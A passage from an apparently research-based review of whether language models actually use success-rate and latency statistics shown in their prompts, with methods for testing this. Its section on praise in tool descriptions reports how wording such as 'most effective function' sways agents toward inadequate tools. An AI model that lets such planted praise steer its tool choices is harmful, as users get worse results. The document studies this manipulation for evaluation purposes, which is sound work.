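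The damage was smaller in a debugging task, where the model read the results of four attempted patches and then chose and tried others. Shuffled scores changed its first choice in 60% of cases, but its final submission in only 17%. The average score on hidden tests fell from 1.000 to 0.875. Test results probably let the model recover from most of its bad first choices. Xu and colleagues did not measure latency in either task.

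### Explicit values and model size

In *Do Large Language Models Learn Human-Like Strategic Preferences?*, a 2025 REALM workshop paper, Roberts, Moore and Fisher tested every assignment of three scores to three options. For example, a prompt gave 5 points to A1, 10 to A2 and 20 to A3, then ended with "A1 is". They recorded the probabilities that the model would continue with "best" and with "worst", and did the same for A2 and A3. The three labels can appear in six orders, and the three scores can be assigned to them in six ways, which makes 36 prompts. Across the full set, high scores appear equally often with each label and in each position.

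The task requires no averaging or allowance for sample size, yet only five of the 19 open models tended to rate higher-valued options as better. One of the five, Phi-2, did not show the opposite pattern for "worst". Larger models followed the values more closely and were less sensitive to the labels. Roberts and colleagues suggest that a model may need a certain size to acquire the behaviour, but size does not guarantee it.

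The stability test used 50 copies of each model, each with random parts of the network switched off. A preference that depends on a few components should disappear in many of the copies. Solar and Mistral kept their preferences, while those of Gemma and Llama-2 were brittle, a difference that choice shares from the unperturbed models would not show.

All of these models are several generations old, so the findings are a poor guide to how current models respond to a table. The experiment also measured the probability of a word of praise rather than which action a model takes, and a model that calls A3 the best option might still choose another when acting as an agent.

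### Shuffled, missing and corrupted feedback

Experiments on longer tasks often compare final results under true and false feedback, without looking at individual choices. In *Can AI Scientist Agents Learn from Lab-in-the-Loop Feedback?*, Wainrib, Bodinier and colleagues (2026) had models search for genes that alter a given feature of a cell when switched off. In each campaign, the model chose 100 genes per round for ten rounds, from a pool of about 8,000. The experimenters ran ten campaigns for each of ten features. In the control condition, they shuffled the hit and miss labels within each round, so the model saw the right number of hits, but assigned to genes at random.

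| Chooser and feedback | Average hits |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, true labels | 29.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, no results | 20.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, shuffled labels | 18.4 |
| Random choice | 11.0 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 benefited from feedback only when the labels were correct. Without feedback, its prior preferences, which came from its knowledge of biology, led it to nearly twice as many hits as random choice.

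Wainrib and colleagues report that Gupta and colleagues (2025) had reached the opposite conclusion. Gupta and colleagues ran a similar shuffle on an earlier agent, found comparable performance with true and false labels, and concluded that such models do not learn from experimental results in the prompt. The disagreement may be partly due to how often models choose unavailable options. In Wainrib and colleagues' test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained no significant benefit from feedback, with 21.8 hits against 20.1. But 45% of the genes it proposed were not on the list of available ones, and the system replaced many of them with random picks. For Sonnet 4.6, only 9% were not on the list. The newer model may be better in other ways too, so this doesn't settle the matter. Still, a tester who sees no change in how often a model chooses an action should check how many responses named an available one.

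Withholding results is a less precise test than shuffling them, because it also shortens the prompt and changes its form. *AgentHPOBench* (Huai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gave models five attempts to improve the settings of published machine-learning experiments. Scores were set so that 0 matches the starting point and 1 matches a reference result from the original work. When Qwen3-32B could not see the metrics and logs from its own attempts, its average score fell from 0.148 to 0.052. *Biology-in-the-loop* (2026) also reports that several model families did better on another gene-selection task when they had access to earlier results. A method trained specifically to use feedback gained more from it than the general models did.

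Statistics blocks are summaries, and the evidence that models respond to summaries is less encouraging. In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues altered the stored experience of four agent memory systems, using 13 models in all. This experience included full records of past tasks and short lessons drawn from them. Performance usually fell sharply when they emptied the full records or replaced them with irrelevant ones, but corrupting the lessons or replacing them with strings of symbols often made almost no difference.

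In a system that stored only lessons, removing them lowered performance on web tasks, but replacing them with meaningless symbols that filled the same space had little effect. The presence of a block of text seems to have helped more than its content. Zhao and colleagues attribute this partly to many of the lessons being too vague to guide a decision. A success rate attached to a named action is much more specific, and GPT-6 Astra clearly used such scores in Xu and colleagues' test. Zhao and colleagues also compared task performance, so they would have missed changes in choices that didn't affect the success rate.

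Their result is still a reason to be cautious about the easiest test a developer can run, comparing the assistant with and without its statistics block, because any improvement could come from the extra text alone. A better way to test whether the numbers matter is to keep the block and swap the figures between its rows.

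## Measuring the effect on quality and latency

A promotion that changes which actions a model picks can make the model's answers more accurate or slower, even if the model assigns actions to questions at random. To judge whether the model chose well, a tester must first calculate this effect, which takes only arithmetic.

### What a change in shares does by itself

Suppose the question-answering assistant answers directly on 50% of questions, retrieves on 40% and asks a clarifying question on 10%. With the success rates and latencies from the example table, its expected accuracy is

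0.5 × 62 + 0.4 × 78 + 0.1 × 85 = 70.7%,

and its average latency is

0.5 × 1.2 + 0.4 × 3.9 + 0.1 × 9 = 3.06 s.

Suppose promoting Retrieve moves the shares to 30%, 60% and 10%. Expected accuracy rises to 73.9% and latency to 3.60 seconds. The calculation uses Retrieve's true rate of 78%, not the promoted figure. Both changes come from the 20% of questions that moved from Answer directly to Retrieve. This shift adds 0.2 × (78 − 62) = 3.2 percentage points to accuracy and 0.2 × (3.9 − 1.2) = 0.54 seconds to latency.

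A program that ignored the questions and chose actions at random in the new proportions would get the same result. We can therefore conclude from the gain that Retrieve is more accurate than Answer directly on average, but not that the model picked the right questions for it. The change may not be an improvement, since the block's goal subtracts 10 points per second, and by that measure the score falls from 40.1 to 37.9.

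The calculation also assumes that the logged averages hold for the questions where the model switched actions, but success rates can differ between types of question. The safest approach is to run every action on every test question, which takes 600 runs for three actions and 200 questions.

A change in accuracy is much harder to detect than a change in choices. Suppose 40 of 200 questions switch from Answer directly to Retrieve, nothing changes on the other 160, and the two actions succeed independently. The 95% interval for the change in accuracy then extends about 4 points either way, so a true gain of 3.2 points could easily look like no gain. Narrowing the interval to 1.6 points either way would take about 1,300 questions.

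### Comparing with random assignment at the same shares

Choosing well task by task means using each action on the questions where it helps most. Imagine that half of the assistant's questions are about familiar facts and half about obscure ones, with these invented success rates:

| Action | Familiar | Obscure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 90% | 34% | 62% |
| Retrieve | 80% | 76% | 78% |

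An assistant that retrieves on a random half of the questions gets 70% right. One that retrieves only on the obscure half gets 83%, and one that retrieves only on the familiar half gets 57%. All three have the same choice shares and, if response times don't depend on the type of question, the same latency.

To separate these cases, let *yᵢ*(*a*) be the result of action *a* on question *i* (1 if correct, 0 if not), and let *wₐ* be the share of questions on which the model chose *a*. Random assignment at the same shares has an expected result on question *i* of

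*bᵢ* = Σ *wₐ* *yᵢ*(*a*),

where the sum runs over the actions. The model's actual accuracy minus the average of *bᵢ* is what its task-by-task choices contributed. A permutation test can check whether that difference is just luck: shuffle the chosen actions among the questions thousands of times, keep the number of uses of each action fixed, and count how often a shuffled assignment does at least as well as the real one.

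For a promotion, the tester should make this comparison both before and after the edit. If accuracy rose from 70.7% to 76%, while the accuracy expected from random assignment rose from 70.7% to 73.9%, then better matching of actions to questions would account for 2.1 of the 5.3 points gained.

In *Task- and Session-Level Model Routing*, Kumar and Saminathan (2026) applied this test to a router, a program that decides which language model handles a task. For each of 290 tasks, they had three outcomes from each of three models (cheap, mid-priced and strong). Of the four routers they studied, only vLLM Semantic Router varied its choices much from task to task.

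| Benchmark | Router's success | Random at the same shares | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| tau2-bench (customer service) | 73.0% | 71.1% | +1.9 |
| RouterBench (single questions) | 40.0% | 39.0% | +1.0 |
| WebArena (web browsing) | 15.0% | 14.7% | +0.3 |
| BFCL v4 (function calls) | 77.2% | 82.4% | −5.2 |

None of the differences between the router and random assignment at the same shares was statistically significant. On tau2-bench, the router beat the cheap model by 18.7 points, but random assignment would have gained 16.8 of those points. The test doesn't prove that the router's matching was worthless, because Kumar and Saminathan could rule out a true difference of more than five points in either direction only on WebArena.

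Wang, White and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided*, tested six commercial routers in 14 settings against a random choice between two well-chosen models at the same average cost. No router beat the random choice, and one fell 10.5 points short. This is a harder test than comparing a router with a random assignment that gives each model the same share of tasks as the router does, because a router that matches tasks to models well can still lose if it spreads them over poor models.

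The same experiments suggest that whether a model reserves its best action for the hardest questions is a poor measure of its choices. When Wang, White and colleagues could send only a fifth of questions to an expensive model, sending the second-hardest fifth gave an accuracy 6.3 points higher than sending the hardest fifth. Both the cheap and the expensive model usually fail on the hardest questions, so choosing between them makes little difference there. Likewise, retrieval helps the assistant most on questions where a document would turn a wrong answer into a right one.

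*CoVeR* (2026) tests a router that decides when a retrieval system can skip a call to a checking model, and compares it with random skipping that saves the same number of calls. On all three datasets, the router was more likely than random skipping to stop at the same point as a system that always makes the call. The rates were 91.0% against 84.6%, 88.6% against 81.6%, and 97.6% against 97.0%. These figures measure agreement with the full system, and higher agreement need not mean more correct answers.

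All of these are routing programs, not language models reading a table of success rates. They still show how to run the comparison, and how often gains that seem to come from choosing well on each query come from a favourable mix of options overall.

### Other ways the block can change the outcome

A statistics block can also affect an answer without changing which action the model picks. It makes the prompt longer and may lead the model to reason for longer. If it includes records of failures, those may also harm the answer.

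*The Cost of Failure* (Wang, An and colleagues, 2026) reports how often Qwen3-8B completed tasks in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, with different amounts of failure in its history. The model completed 40.1% of tasks when the history contained no failed actions, and 6.7% when failed actions and their error messages made up at least 40% of the history. Difficult tasks produce more errors and are also harder to finish, so the gap is weak evidence that the failure records themselves lowered the completion rate.

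In a controlled experiment, tasks were paused partway through and failed turns that left the simulated house unchanged were inserted. The model then continued with the same number of actions remaining. In a comparison condition, the inserted turns were neutral and of the same length.

| Turns inserted a quarter of the way through | Failed turns | Neutral turns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4.7 points | −0.9 points |
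| 2 | −5.7 points | −3.8 points |
| 3 | −8.2 points | −5.6 points |

With three turns, about two thirds of the loss came from adding text of any kind. The failures themselves lowered success by a further 1.9 to 3.8 points across all comparisons, including those with insertions halfway through. Deleting one existing failed turn raised success by 2.0 to 2.5 points, though this also shortened the prompt.

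A row reading "124 correct out of 200" is much shorter than 76 transcripts of failed answers, so replacing transcripts with counts might avoid much of this harm. The experiment didn't test that, and it covered one small model in one environment.

Extra reasoning mainly affects latency. If a model writes 50 tokens per second, 100 extra tokens about the table add two seconds to each response, almost four times the 0.54 seconds from the shift in shares. A latency figure that covers only the chosen action would not include this delay.

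Two further conditions can separate these effects from the change in choices. In one, ordinary code fixes the action for each question, and the tester compares the answers with and without the block, so any difference cannot come from the choice of action. In the other, the model chooses with the block in its prompt, and a second call without the block carries out the action. The tester should time both calls together, because the user waits for both.

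### Scores for the current question

The best-documented experiment that shows an agent numbers and measures the quality of its answers uses signals about each question rather than statistics about each action. In *CALVERT*, Vinod, Ding and Stengel-Eskin (2026) gave a question-answering agent "telemetry" about its current draft answer. One set of scores measured the model's confidence in the draft, and another, from a separate checking model, measured how well the retrieved passages supported it. The prompt did not include how often retrieval had worked in the past.

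At each turn, the agent could accept the answer, retrieve more evidence, rewrite the answer from the evidence it had, or split the question into parts. On WiTQA, a set of simple factual questions, it chose only between answering from memory and retrieving evidence first. Vinod and colleagues used 300 questions per benchmark and scored answers by F1, which measures word overlap between an answer and the reference, on a scale from 0 to 100.

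| Benchmark | Model | F1 without telemetry | F1 with telemetry | Change in turns per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Mistral-24B | 67.9 | 65.2 | −2.61 |
| HotpotQA | Qwen3-32B | 71.1 | 72.5 | −1.26 |
| 2Wiki | Mistral-24B | 68.0 | 70.8 | −0.60 |
| 2Wiki | Qwen3-32B | 66.0 | 69.7 | −1.87 |
| MuSiQue | Mistral-24B | 32.7 | 34.7 | +0.23 |
| MuSiQue | Qwen3-32B | 42.6 | 42.4 | −0.64 |
| WiTQA | Mistral-24B | 87.5 | 89.2 | +0.30 |
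| WiTQA | Qwen3-32B | 82.2 | 86.9 | +0.25 |

The evidence for better answers is mixed. Only three of the eight changes in F1 have a 95% interval that excludes zero: the gains for Qwen3-32B on 2Wiki and WiTQA, and the loss for Mistral-24B on HotpotQA. The effect on behaviour is clearer, with a statistically significant fall in the number of turns in five cases and a rise in both WiTQA cases.

On WiTQA, both models retrieved more often with telemetry, and F1 may have risen just because retrieval helps on average. Qwen3-32B gained mostly on questions about rare subjects, where retrieval should help most, which suggests that it also chose better when to retrieve. A comparison with random retrieval at the same higher rate would show how much of the gain came from retrieving more and how much from choosing better. On 2Wiki, Qwen3-32B scored higher with fewer turns, which is harder to explain by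 extra searching.

It is also unclear how much of the effect came from the numbers. The prompt with telemetry included advice on when to use each action, such as retrieving when confidence is low, and the comparison prompt did not. On HotpotQA, Qwen3-32B's actions were consistent with the scores, with an average confidence of 0.98 when it accepted an answer and 0.59 when it retrieved. But a model without the scores might also accept its high-confidence answers, so this pattern alone doesn't show that Qwen3-32B used the scores.

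Vinod and colleagues measured total computation in four of the cases, and it rose by 159% to 247%, although the number of turns fell in three of them. Producing the confidence scores requires extra samples from the model. Total computation doesn't determine latency either, since some of it can run in parallel, but the result is a reason to measure latency directly rather than infer it from the number of actions.

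Showing only part of the telemetry could make answers much worse. With confidence scores alone, Qwen3-32B's F1 on 2Wiki fell to 39.2, from 66.0 with no telemetry, and its turns rose from 7.36 to 8.44. The agent kept rewriting answers and splitting questions until it ran out of turns. In this condition, the model's confidence was measured before retrieval and never updated, so a low score may have led the agent to continue even after it had found good evidence.

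The smaller Qwen3-8B did worse with telemetry in its prompt than without it. After reinforcement learning with the scores visible, its F1 on 200 HotpotQA questions was 45.6, compared with 39.7 after the same training without them. The information was therefore useful, but the untrained model could not use it to make better choices. A developer who adds a statistics block to a small model's prompt should measure answer quality as well as the model's choices, since a model can respond to the statistics and do worse as a result.

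### Records of similar cases

Records of how each action performed on similar past questions are closer to per-action statistics. *Learning Agent Routing from Early Experience* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) had a language model choose between a direct answer from GPT-4o and a much slower agent that could search and use tools. For each new question, the prompt included similar past questions with both systems' answers and response times, but no averages or correctness labels, so the model had to judge the past answers itself.

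The table gives the results on new questions from two benchmarks, MMLU (academic multiple choice) and GAIA (tasks that often need several steps). The last row is calculated from the other figures and does not appear in the study. It describes a random mix of the two systems with the same average response time as the router.

| Method | MMLU accuracy | MMLU time | GAIA accuracy | GAIA time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
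| Direct answer | 86.0% | 4.2 s | 23% | 5.2 s |
| Agent | 98.2% | 147.3 s | 66.7% | 393.4 s |
| Router | 87.7% | 36.1 s | 56.7% | 197.0 s |
| Random mix | 88.7% | 36.1 s | 44.6% | 197.0 s |

On MMLU, the router was no better than the random mix. On GAIA it was 12 points better, which suggests that it was choosing task by task, but the accuracies are consistent with only 30 GAIA questions, which would make the difference fewer than four questions. Over both benchmarks, the router reached 77% accuracy, and a random mix with the same average time would reach about 73%. The headline result was a 60.6% saving in time compared with the agent and a 28.6% relative gain in accuracy over direct answers, but a random mix would also show a large saving and a large gain.

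Wang, Qiu and colleagues scored routing decisions from 0 to 1. They counted the faster system as the right choice when both answers were correct, and the agent when both were wrong. On the new questions, adding records to a prompt that otherwise only described the two systems raised GPT-5's score from 0.26 to 0.54, but lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 0.58 to 0.42 and Claude Sonnet 4's from 0.56 to 0.51. Asking the models to reason through the records in set steps raised the scores to 0.61 for GPT-5, 0.54 for Gemini and 0.56 for Claude, so only GPT-5 scored higher than it had without records.

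The records looked more useful on the original questions and their paraphrases, where all three models improved. But the store of past cases consisted of those same original questions, so the model could often find the question it was trying to route there. A test of whether past results help should use questions that are not in the store.

### Past waiting times and remaining budgets

*Learning to Wait* (She, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested an agent whose prompt included past durations. The agent started one of three commands on a simulated computer cluster, then decided how long to wait before checking whether the command had finished. The commands took 35, 45 and 55 seconds on average. For each earlier command, the history listed how long the agent had waited and how many times it had checked. These are per-action records, but the model was choosing a waiting time, not which action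 to take.

The researchers scored each attempt as

*N* × exp((*T*confirm − *T*true) / *T*true),

where *N* is the number of checks, *T*true is when the command finished and *T*confirm is when the agent found out. Lower is better. One check at exactly the right moment scores 1, while one check at 60 seconds for a command that finished at 40 scores about 1.65.

Over 12 rounds, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 started with long waits and shortened them. GPT-5.1 was close to the right wait from the start, and the mid-sized Qwen3-next waited 60 seconds every time. That fixed wait scored reasonably well because 60 seconds was long enough for most commands, so the score alone would not have shown that the model did not adjust its waits based on its history.

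Shorter waits are weak evidence that the other models learned the durations. The prompt instructed them to start with a cautious guess and then wait slightly less each time, for example 10% to 20% less. A model could follow that rule without estimating the durations. She et al. acknowledge that the strategy was guided.

In a longer run, Kimi K2 reduced its waits for the simulated 45-second command from 90 seconds to 45, and then to 40. In its written reasoning, it took the falling waits as a sign that the system had become faster, but it had chosen those waits itself and the command had not changed. A log for an assistant should therefore record how long each action took to finish separately from how long the assistant chose to wait.

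The same study found that reasoning can add to latency. The models' thinking time varied widely. A model might give its waiting time at once, but sometimes it reasoned for so long that the command had already finished.

Prompts can also show how much of its budget an agent has left, rather than how well each action works. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests a tracker that lists the used and remaining calls for each tool after every tool response. With up to 100 calls per tool, the tracker raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on a difficult web-search benchmark from 12.6% to 14.6%, and two other models also improved.

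The tracker saved money compared with a plain agent that had a higher limit, but not compared with one that had the same limit. With a limit of 10 calls per tool, the agent with the tracker scored 12.8% at 6.8 cents per question. The plain agent was about as accurate with a limit of 100, but cost 9.9 cents. With a limit of 10, the plain agent cost 5.2 cents and scored 10.3%. At equal limits, the agent with the tracker was more accurate but also did more searches and viewed more pages, so some of the gain may again come from acting more often. Liu and colleagues also added guidance on how to behave at different budget levels, so the effect is not due to the numbers alone.

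Other displays show token counts. In one prompt from *BAGEN* (2026), the model sees the tokens used in each turn and must estimate how many more it needs. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026), the agent is told after each step how many tokens it has left, and its reasoning counts against the total. The count therefore reflects how much the agent deliberates over its choices, which a table of average latencies per action leaves out.

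## Telling use of the numbers from template-following

Score reassignment and the notation control can show that a model's choices follow the figures even when the tester moves them to other rows or changes how they are written. But a model could pass both tests without weighing anything, if it takes the largest number in the block as a sign of what the developer wants and chooses the row that holds it.

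### The case for template-following

Instruction tuning rewards a model for following requests, including implied ones. When one row of a comparison table stands out, a likely reason for including the table is that the writer wants the reader to pick that row. A model trained to be helpful could learn to pick it without knowing what the columns measure. Pretraining text encourages the same choice, because product comparisons often end by recommending the row with the best figure, and a model that continued the pattern would name that row.

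This explanation accounts for much of the evidence for optimisation, since it also predicts that models will respond to a promotion or to a swap of two success rates. It accounts less well for GPT-6 Astra's choices in Xu and colleagues' test, because that prompt listed separate records and no averages, so no row stood out, and the model was not simply picking the action with the best single score. But a statistics block does print the averages, and a model that can weigh evidence may not do so when the prompt appears to contain the answer.

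### Recommendations as information

One reply is that reading a recommendation correctly is also a use of the information. Someone who orders from the one supplier circled on a list has learned something from the circle. If developers mostly promote actions that work, a model that picks the row that stands out will mostly choose well.

The better a recommendation separates good actions from bad ones, the more it should affect a choice. Suppose developers label 90% of the better actions "best action", but also 30% of the others. The label should then triple the odds that an action is better, raising the probability from 50% to 75%, for example. If every provider praises its own tool, whether good or bad, the praise should not change the odds.

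So the reply works for a summary by a trustworthy developer but not for sales copy. It also matters in practice whether a model's choice depends on what the figures mean or on something that usually accompanies that meaning. Logging software prints whatever it measured, and nobody decides which row will stand out. If the column holds a cost or an error rate, the largest figure belongs to the worst action, and a model that treats that figure as a recommendation will choose badly.

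### Five tests and what each explanation predicts

In one example, the prompt contains a block with two rows, each based on 200 uses. Answer directly was correct 62% of the time and Retrieve 78%. The goal is the highest percentage correct, with no penalty for latency, and the model picks Retrieve. The table shows the expected result under each explanation when the tester changes the prompt.

| Change | If the model weighs the figures | If it follows the form |
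|---|---|---|
| Relabel 62% and 78% as "errors (lower is better)" | Switches to Answer directly | Stays with Retrieve, which has the larger number |
| Report the original results as errors, 38% and 22% | Stays with Retrieve | Switches to Answer directly |
| Delete the figures and call Retrieve "highly effective" | Prefers Retrieve only as far as the source of the praise deserves | Prefers Retrieve about as strongly as before |
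| Keep the figures and call Answer directly "highly effective" | Stays with Retrieve | Switches to Answer directly |
| Mark the figures as sample data from another system | Chooses as it would without a block | Stays with Retrieve |
| Swap the two rows | Stays with Retrieve | Switches, if it was following position |

Reversing the metric takes two versions because a model that always retrieves can look like either a template-follower or a careful reader. It looks like a template-follower when 62% and 78% are relabeled as error rates, and like a careful reader when the original results are restated as error rates of 38% and 22%. Only a model that weighs the figures switches actions in the first version and keeps retrieving in the second, as the table predicts. The counts also have to match the new label, so in the first version "156 correct out of 200" becomes "156 wrong out of 200".

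A model that follows the template may choose the action with the largest number, the one described with a word of praise, or the one in a particular position. It may ignore one of these cues but follow another, so passing a test for one is weak evidence that it would pass tests for the others.

### Reversing the metric

The oldest related evidence is about labels rather than scores. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), Min and colleagues gave models a few worked examples of a task, each an input with its label, but replaced the correct labels with random ones. Performance barely fell across a range of classification and multiple-choice tasks. The set of possible labels, the kind of input text and the overall format mattered more than whether each label was right.

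Later work narrowed that conclusion. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) explains that random and flipped labels are different tests. With random labels, the true answer still counts as correct, so a model that can already recognise hate speech does well by ignoring the labels in the examples. With flipped labels, the model has to infer the new rule from the examples, and its prior knowledge leads it to the wrong answer. All the models in that study learned flipped labels on tasks about understanding a given text.

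Models found flipping labels harder in other experiments. In *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025), a model had to say whether a series of steps led back to the start, with "yes" and "no" swapped. It struggled severely with only the examples in the prompt, and did much better after fine-tuning. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that small models cannot flip their labels at all. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), a model adopted flipped sentiment labels, but needed substantially more examples than it did to adopt a persona. Telling a model that "lower is better" may likewise not be enough to overcome a strong association between high numbers and good results.

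Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, found a case where the labels in the examples strongly affect accuracy. Six models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters were given eight examples, all labeled "cat", and then a description of a dog. Their accuracy was at most 12%, compared with 51% to 86% when the examples had balanced labels. Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 42% with seven "cat" labels to 0% with eight. When the labels were five different nonsense words, four models put 42% to 67% of their probability on those words and less than 0.2% on "dog". The models seem to have treated the labels in the prompt as the full list of possible answers.

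These models had no instruction tuning, and eight identical labels are reasonable evidence that the answer is always the same. In one instruction-tuned model, the usual chat format reduced the gap to 18 points. But a raw log with Retrieve on every line could still affect a model much as the identical labels did. A statistics block that lists every action once avoids the problem.

*Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* (Kwon, Koh and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiment to a reversed metric. Models repeatedly attempted the same programming problem or simulated science task, with their earlier attempts and scores in the prompt. In one condition the scores were reversed, so the best attempt appeared to be the worst. Qwen-3.5-9B still did far better than with no history, and its results were closer to those with true scores than to those with no history.

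In a second test, six models received five fixed attempts at each of 60 programming problems. True scores beat flipped scores, random scores and no history in only 14 of the 360 combinations of model and problem. This count probably understates the effect of the scores, because ties counted against them and the history gave no improvement in 213 combinations.

Qwen-3.5-9B used the scores. Kwon and colleagues put ten attempts at a problem in the prompt and measured how often a new program reproduced the best one. The rate was 1.8% without scores, 3.0% with true scores and 1.6% when the prompt gave that attempt the lowest score. Position had a much larger effect, since moving the best attempt to the end of the prompt, with its true score, raised the rate to 13.2%. Position alone doesn't explain this increase, because moving the worst attempt to the end raised its rate by less than a percentage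 point.

A score is easier to use when the task is to choose among named actions. A programmer who learns that an earlier attempt passed 40% of its tests still has to work out what to fix, while someone who learns that Retrieve succeeds 40% of the time can choose another action. The models were also small or mid-sized. *Reward Is Enough* (2025), which used a similar method, reports that performance dropped when the rewards were missing.

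Flipping the scores also differs from reversing the stated direction, because flipping them makes the prompt false. A model that relied on the flipped scores would have imitated the worst programs. No published experiment appears to keep a per-action metric accurate and change only whether high or low is better.

Shopping decisions offer indirect evidence, since buyers want high ratings but low prices. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) tested 17 models in more than 80,000 trials. For 14 of the models, a higher rating raised a product's chance of selection by 30 to 80 percentage points. When the ratings were equal, the models became much more sensitive to price, and Llama 4 Maverick favoured the cheaper product by 93.2 points. If it had simply picked the largest number, it would have chosen the more expensive product. But it is common knowledge that a low price is good, so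 an unfamiliar column headed "cost index (lower is better)" would be a harder test.

### Praise without numbers

Praise alone can strongly affect which tool a model chooses. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, later retitled *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) used 258 requests from BFCL, a function-calling benchmark. For each request, they gave a model two copies of the right tool, one with an edited description, and ran the pair in both orders. The table gives the ratio of correct uses of the edited tool to correct uses of the original.

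| Addition to the description | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Should be called whenever possible | 3.02 | 1.96 |
| Most effective function for the purpose | 4.41 | 3.19 |
| Both of these claims | 7.48 | 7.84 |
| Trusted by over 10,000 users | 1.25 | 1.02 |
| Trusted by over 100,000 users | 1.29 | 1.01 |
| Trusted by over 10,000,000 users | 1.27 | 0.98 |
| Several edits combined | 12.19 | 11.22 |

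The user-count rows are the most informative for testing whether a model uses the numbers. GPT-4.1 favoured a tool with a user count, but making the count a thousand times larger made no difference. The model seems to have responded to the presence of a number rather than its size, as template-following predicts. However, a sceptical reader might also discount an unverifiable claim about popularity, whatever its size, and popularity is a weaker guide to quality than a success rate. The sentence about calling the tool whenever possible contains an instruction, so some of its effect may come from the model obeying it.

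Faghih and colleagues conclude that models need another source of information that reflects how each tool has behaved in past use. This amounts to a proposal for per-action statistics, which will only help if models give them more weight than they give to praise.

*Advertising to Agents* (Wang, 2026) directly compared praise with checkable specifications in tool descriptions, using GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini. Each trial offered two tools with the same basic description. One description could also include praise, such as "A world-class weather forecast tool", or a checkable specification, such as a 9 km forecast grid. A script confirmed that the praise contained no numbers, units or capability words.

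Four kinds of praise together raised the tool's share by 44 points for nano and 43 for mini. A single superlative added 31 points for nano and 39 for mini, and the specification added about 28 and 40. On three task types that Wang had held back for a final check, the four kinds together still added 35 and 31 points, but no single kind had a clear effect.

The combined praise multiplied nano's odds of picking the tool by about 23, and mini's by about 10. Nano's response would be justified only if such praise were about 23 times as common on better tools as on worse ones. Wang's analysis of the providers' incentives suggests otherwise. Praise is easy to add and wins traffic, so every provider has a reason to add it, and if they all do, it doesn't indicate which tool is better.

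In this comparison, the models gave claims no extra weight for being checkable. This doesn't establish that they would treat measured results as just another kind of praise, because the specification was not a success rate and a finer forecast grid may have been irrelevant to some requests.

### Wording against numbers

Wang also put praise and numbers in conflict. One tool had a limit too small for the task, the other could do the job, and the praise went to the tool that could not. These are the shares of trials in which GPT-5.4-nano picked the inadequate tool:

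| Task | Limits of the two tools | Without praise | With four kinds of praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handle a 300 MB file | 5 MB, 2 GB | 50% | 80% |
| Find 15 sources | 5, 20 | 8% | 68% |
| Run code for 5 minutes | 10 seconds, 30 minutes | 8% | 50% |
| Book a meeting for 40 people | 5, 100 | 5% | 35% |
| Email 120 recipients | 3, 500 | 0% | 20% |
| Analyse 250,000 rows | 1,000, 10 million | 3% | 13% |

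Nano mostly chose the right tool without praise, so it could use the numbers, but with praise it often chose wrongly. Neither explanation fully describes this model, and the balance seems to depend on how hard the comparison is. Praise caused the most errors when the limits were in different units from the request or fell only a little short of it. When the inadequate tool lacked a region or language that the task required, nano never picked it, however strong the praise. GPT-5.4-mini was more robust and failed only on the search task, where praise raised its wrong choices from 0% to 43%.

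Layout also mattered. On the four tasks in Wang's main analysis, nano picked the adequate tool in 49% of trials when praise and limits appeared in ordinary sentences, and in 75% when the limits appeared in labelled fields beside the same praise. Without praise, the rates were 84% with ordinary sentences and 88% with labelled fields, so the labelled fields helped mostly by weakening the effect of the praise.

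Wording can also push choices in one direction regardless of the facts. Liu and Han (2026), in *Asking Earns Nothing*, studied 223 pairs of requests in BFCL's longer conversations. One request in each pair was complete, and the other lacked a needed value or tool. In one example, the user wants 100 shares at $150 but doesn't name the company. The model should act on the complete request and ask about the incomplete one. Liu and Han averaged the success rates on the two kinds of request, so a model that always acts and one that always asks both score 50%.

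They then added a short instruction to the prompt. They told GPT-5.4 to act immediately without asking questions, and gemma-4-31B-it to ask whenever required information was missing.

| Model and prompt | Acts on complete requests | Holds back on incomplete ones | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, no addition | 83.4% | 78.0% | 80.7% |
| GPT-5.4, told to act | 97.8% | 65.9% | 81.8% |
| Gemma, no addition | 97.8% | 59.2% | 78.5% |
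| Gemma, told to ask first | 95.1% | 70.9% | 83.0% |

GPT-5.4 acted more often on both complete and incomplete requests, and the 95% interval for the change in its average was −2.5 to +4.8 points. The instruction told it to act only "as long as you have enough information", so a model that applied this condition would not have started acting on more of the incomplete requests. Gemma's average rose by 4.5 points (interval 1.8 to 7.1), which shows that wording can sometimes improve a decision. The benchmark's official score would have hidden this difference, because it rose by 13.5 to 23.5 points for GPT-5.4 and fell in three of the four categories for Gemma.

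The same scoring would suit a promotion. The tester picks equal numbers of questions on which Retrieve is right and on which it is wrong. If the promotion raises Retrieve's share equally in both groups, it has made the model retrieve more often without making it better at choosing when to retrieve. The promoted rate can still be working as intended, because one figure for all questions doesn't indicate which of them need a document.

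### Figures and records that carry no information

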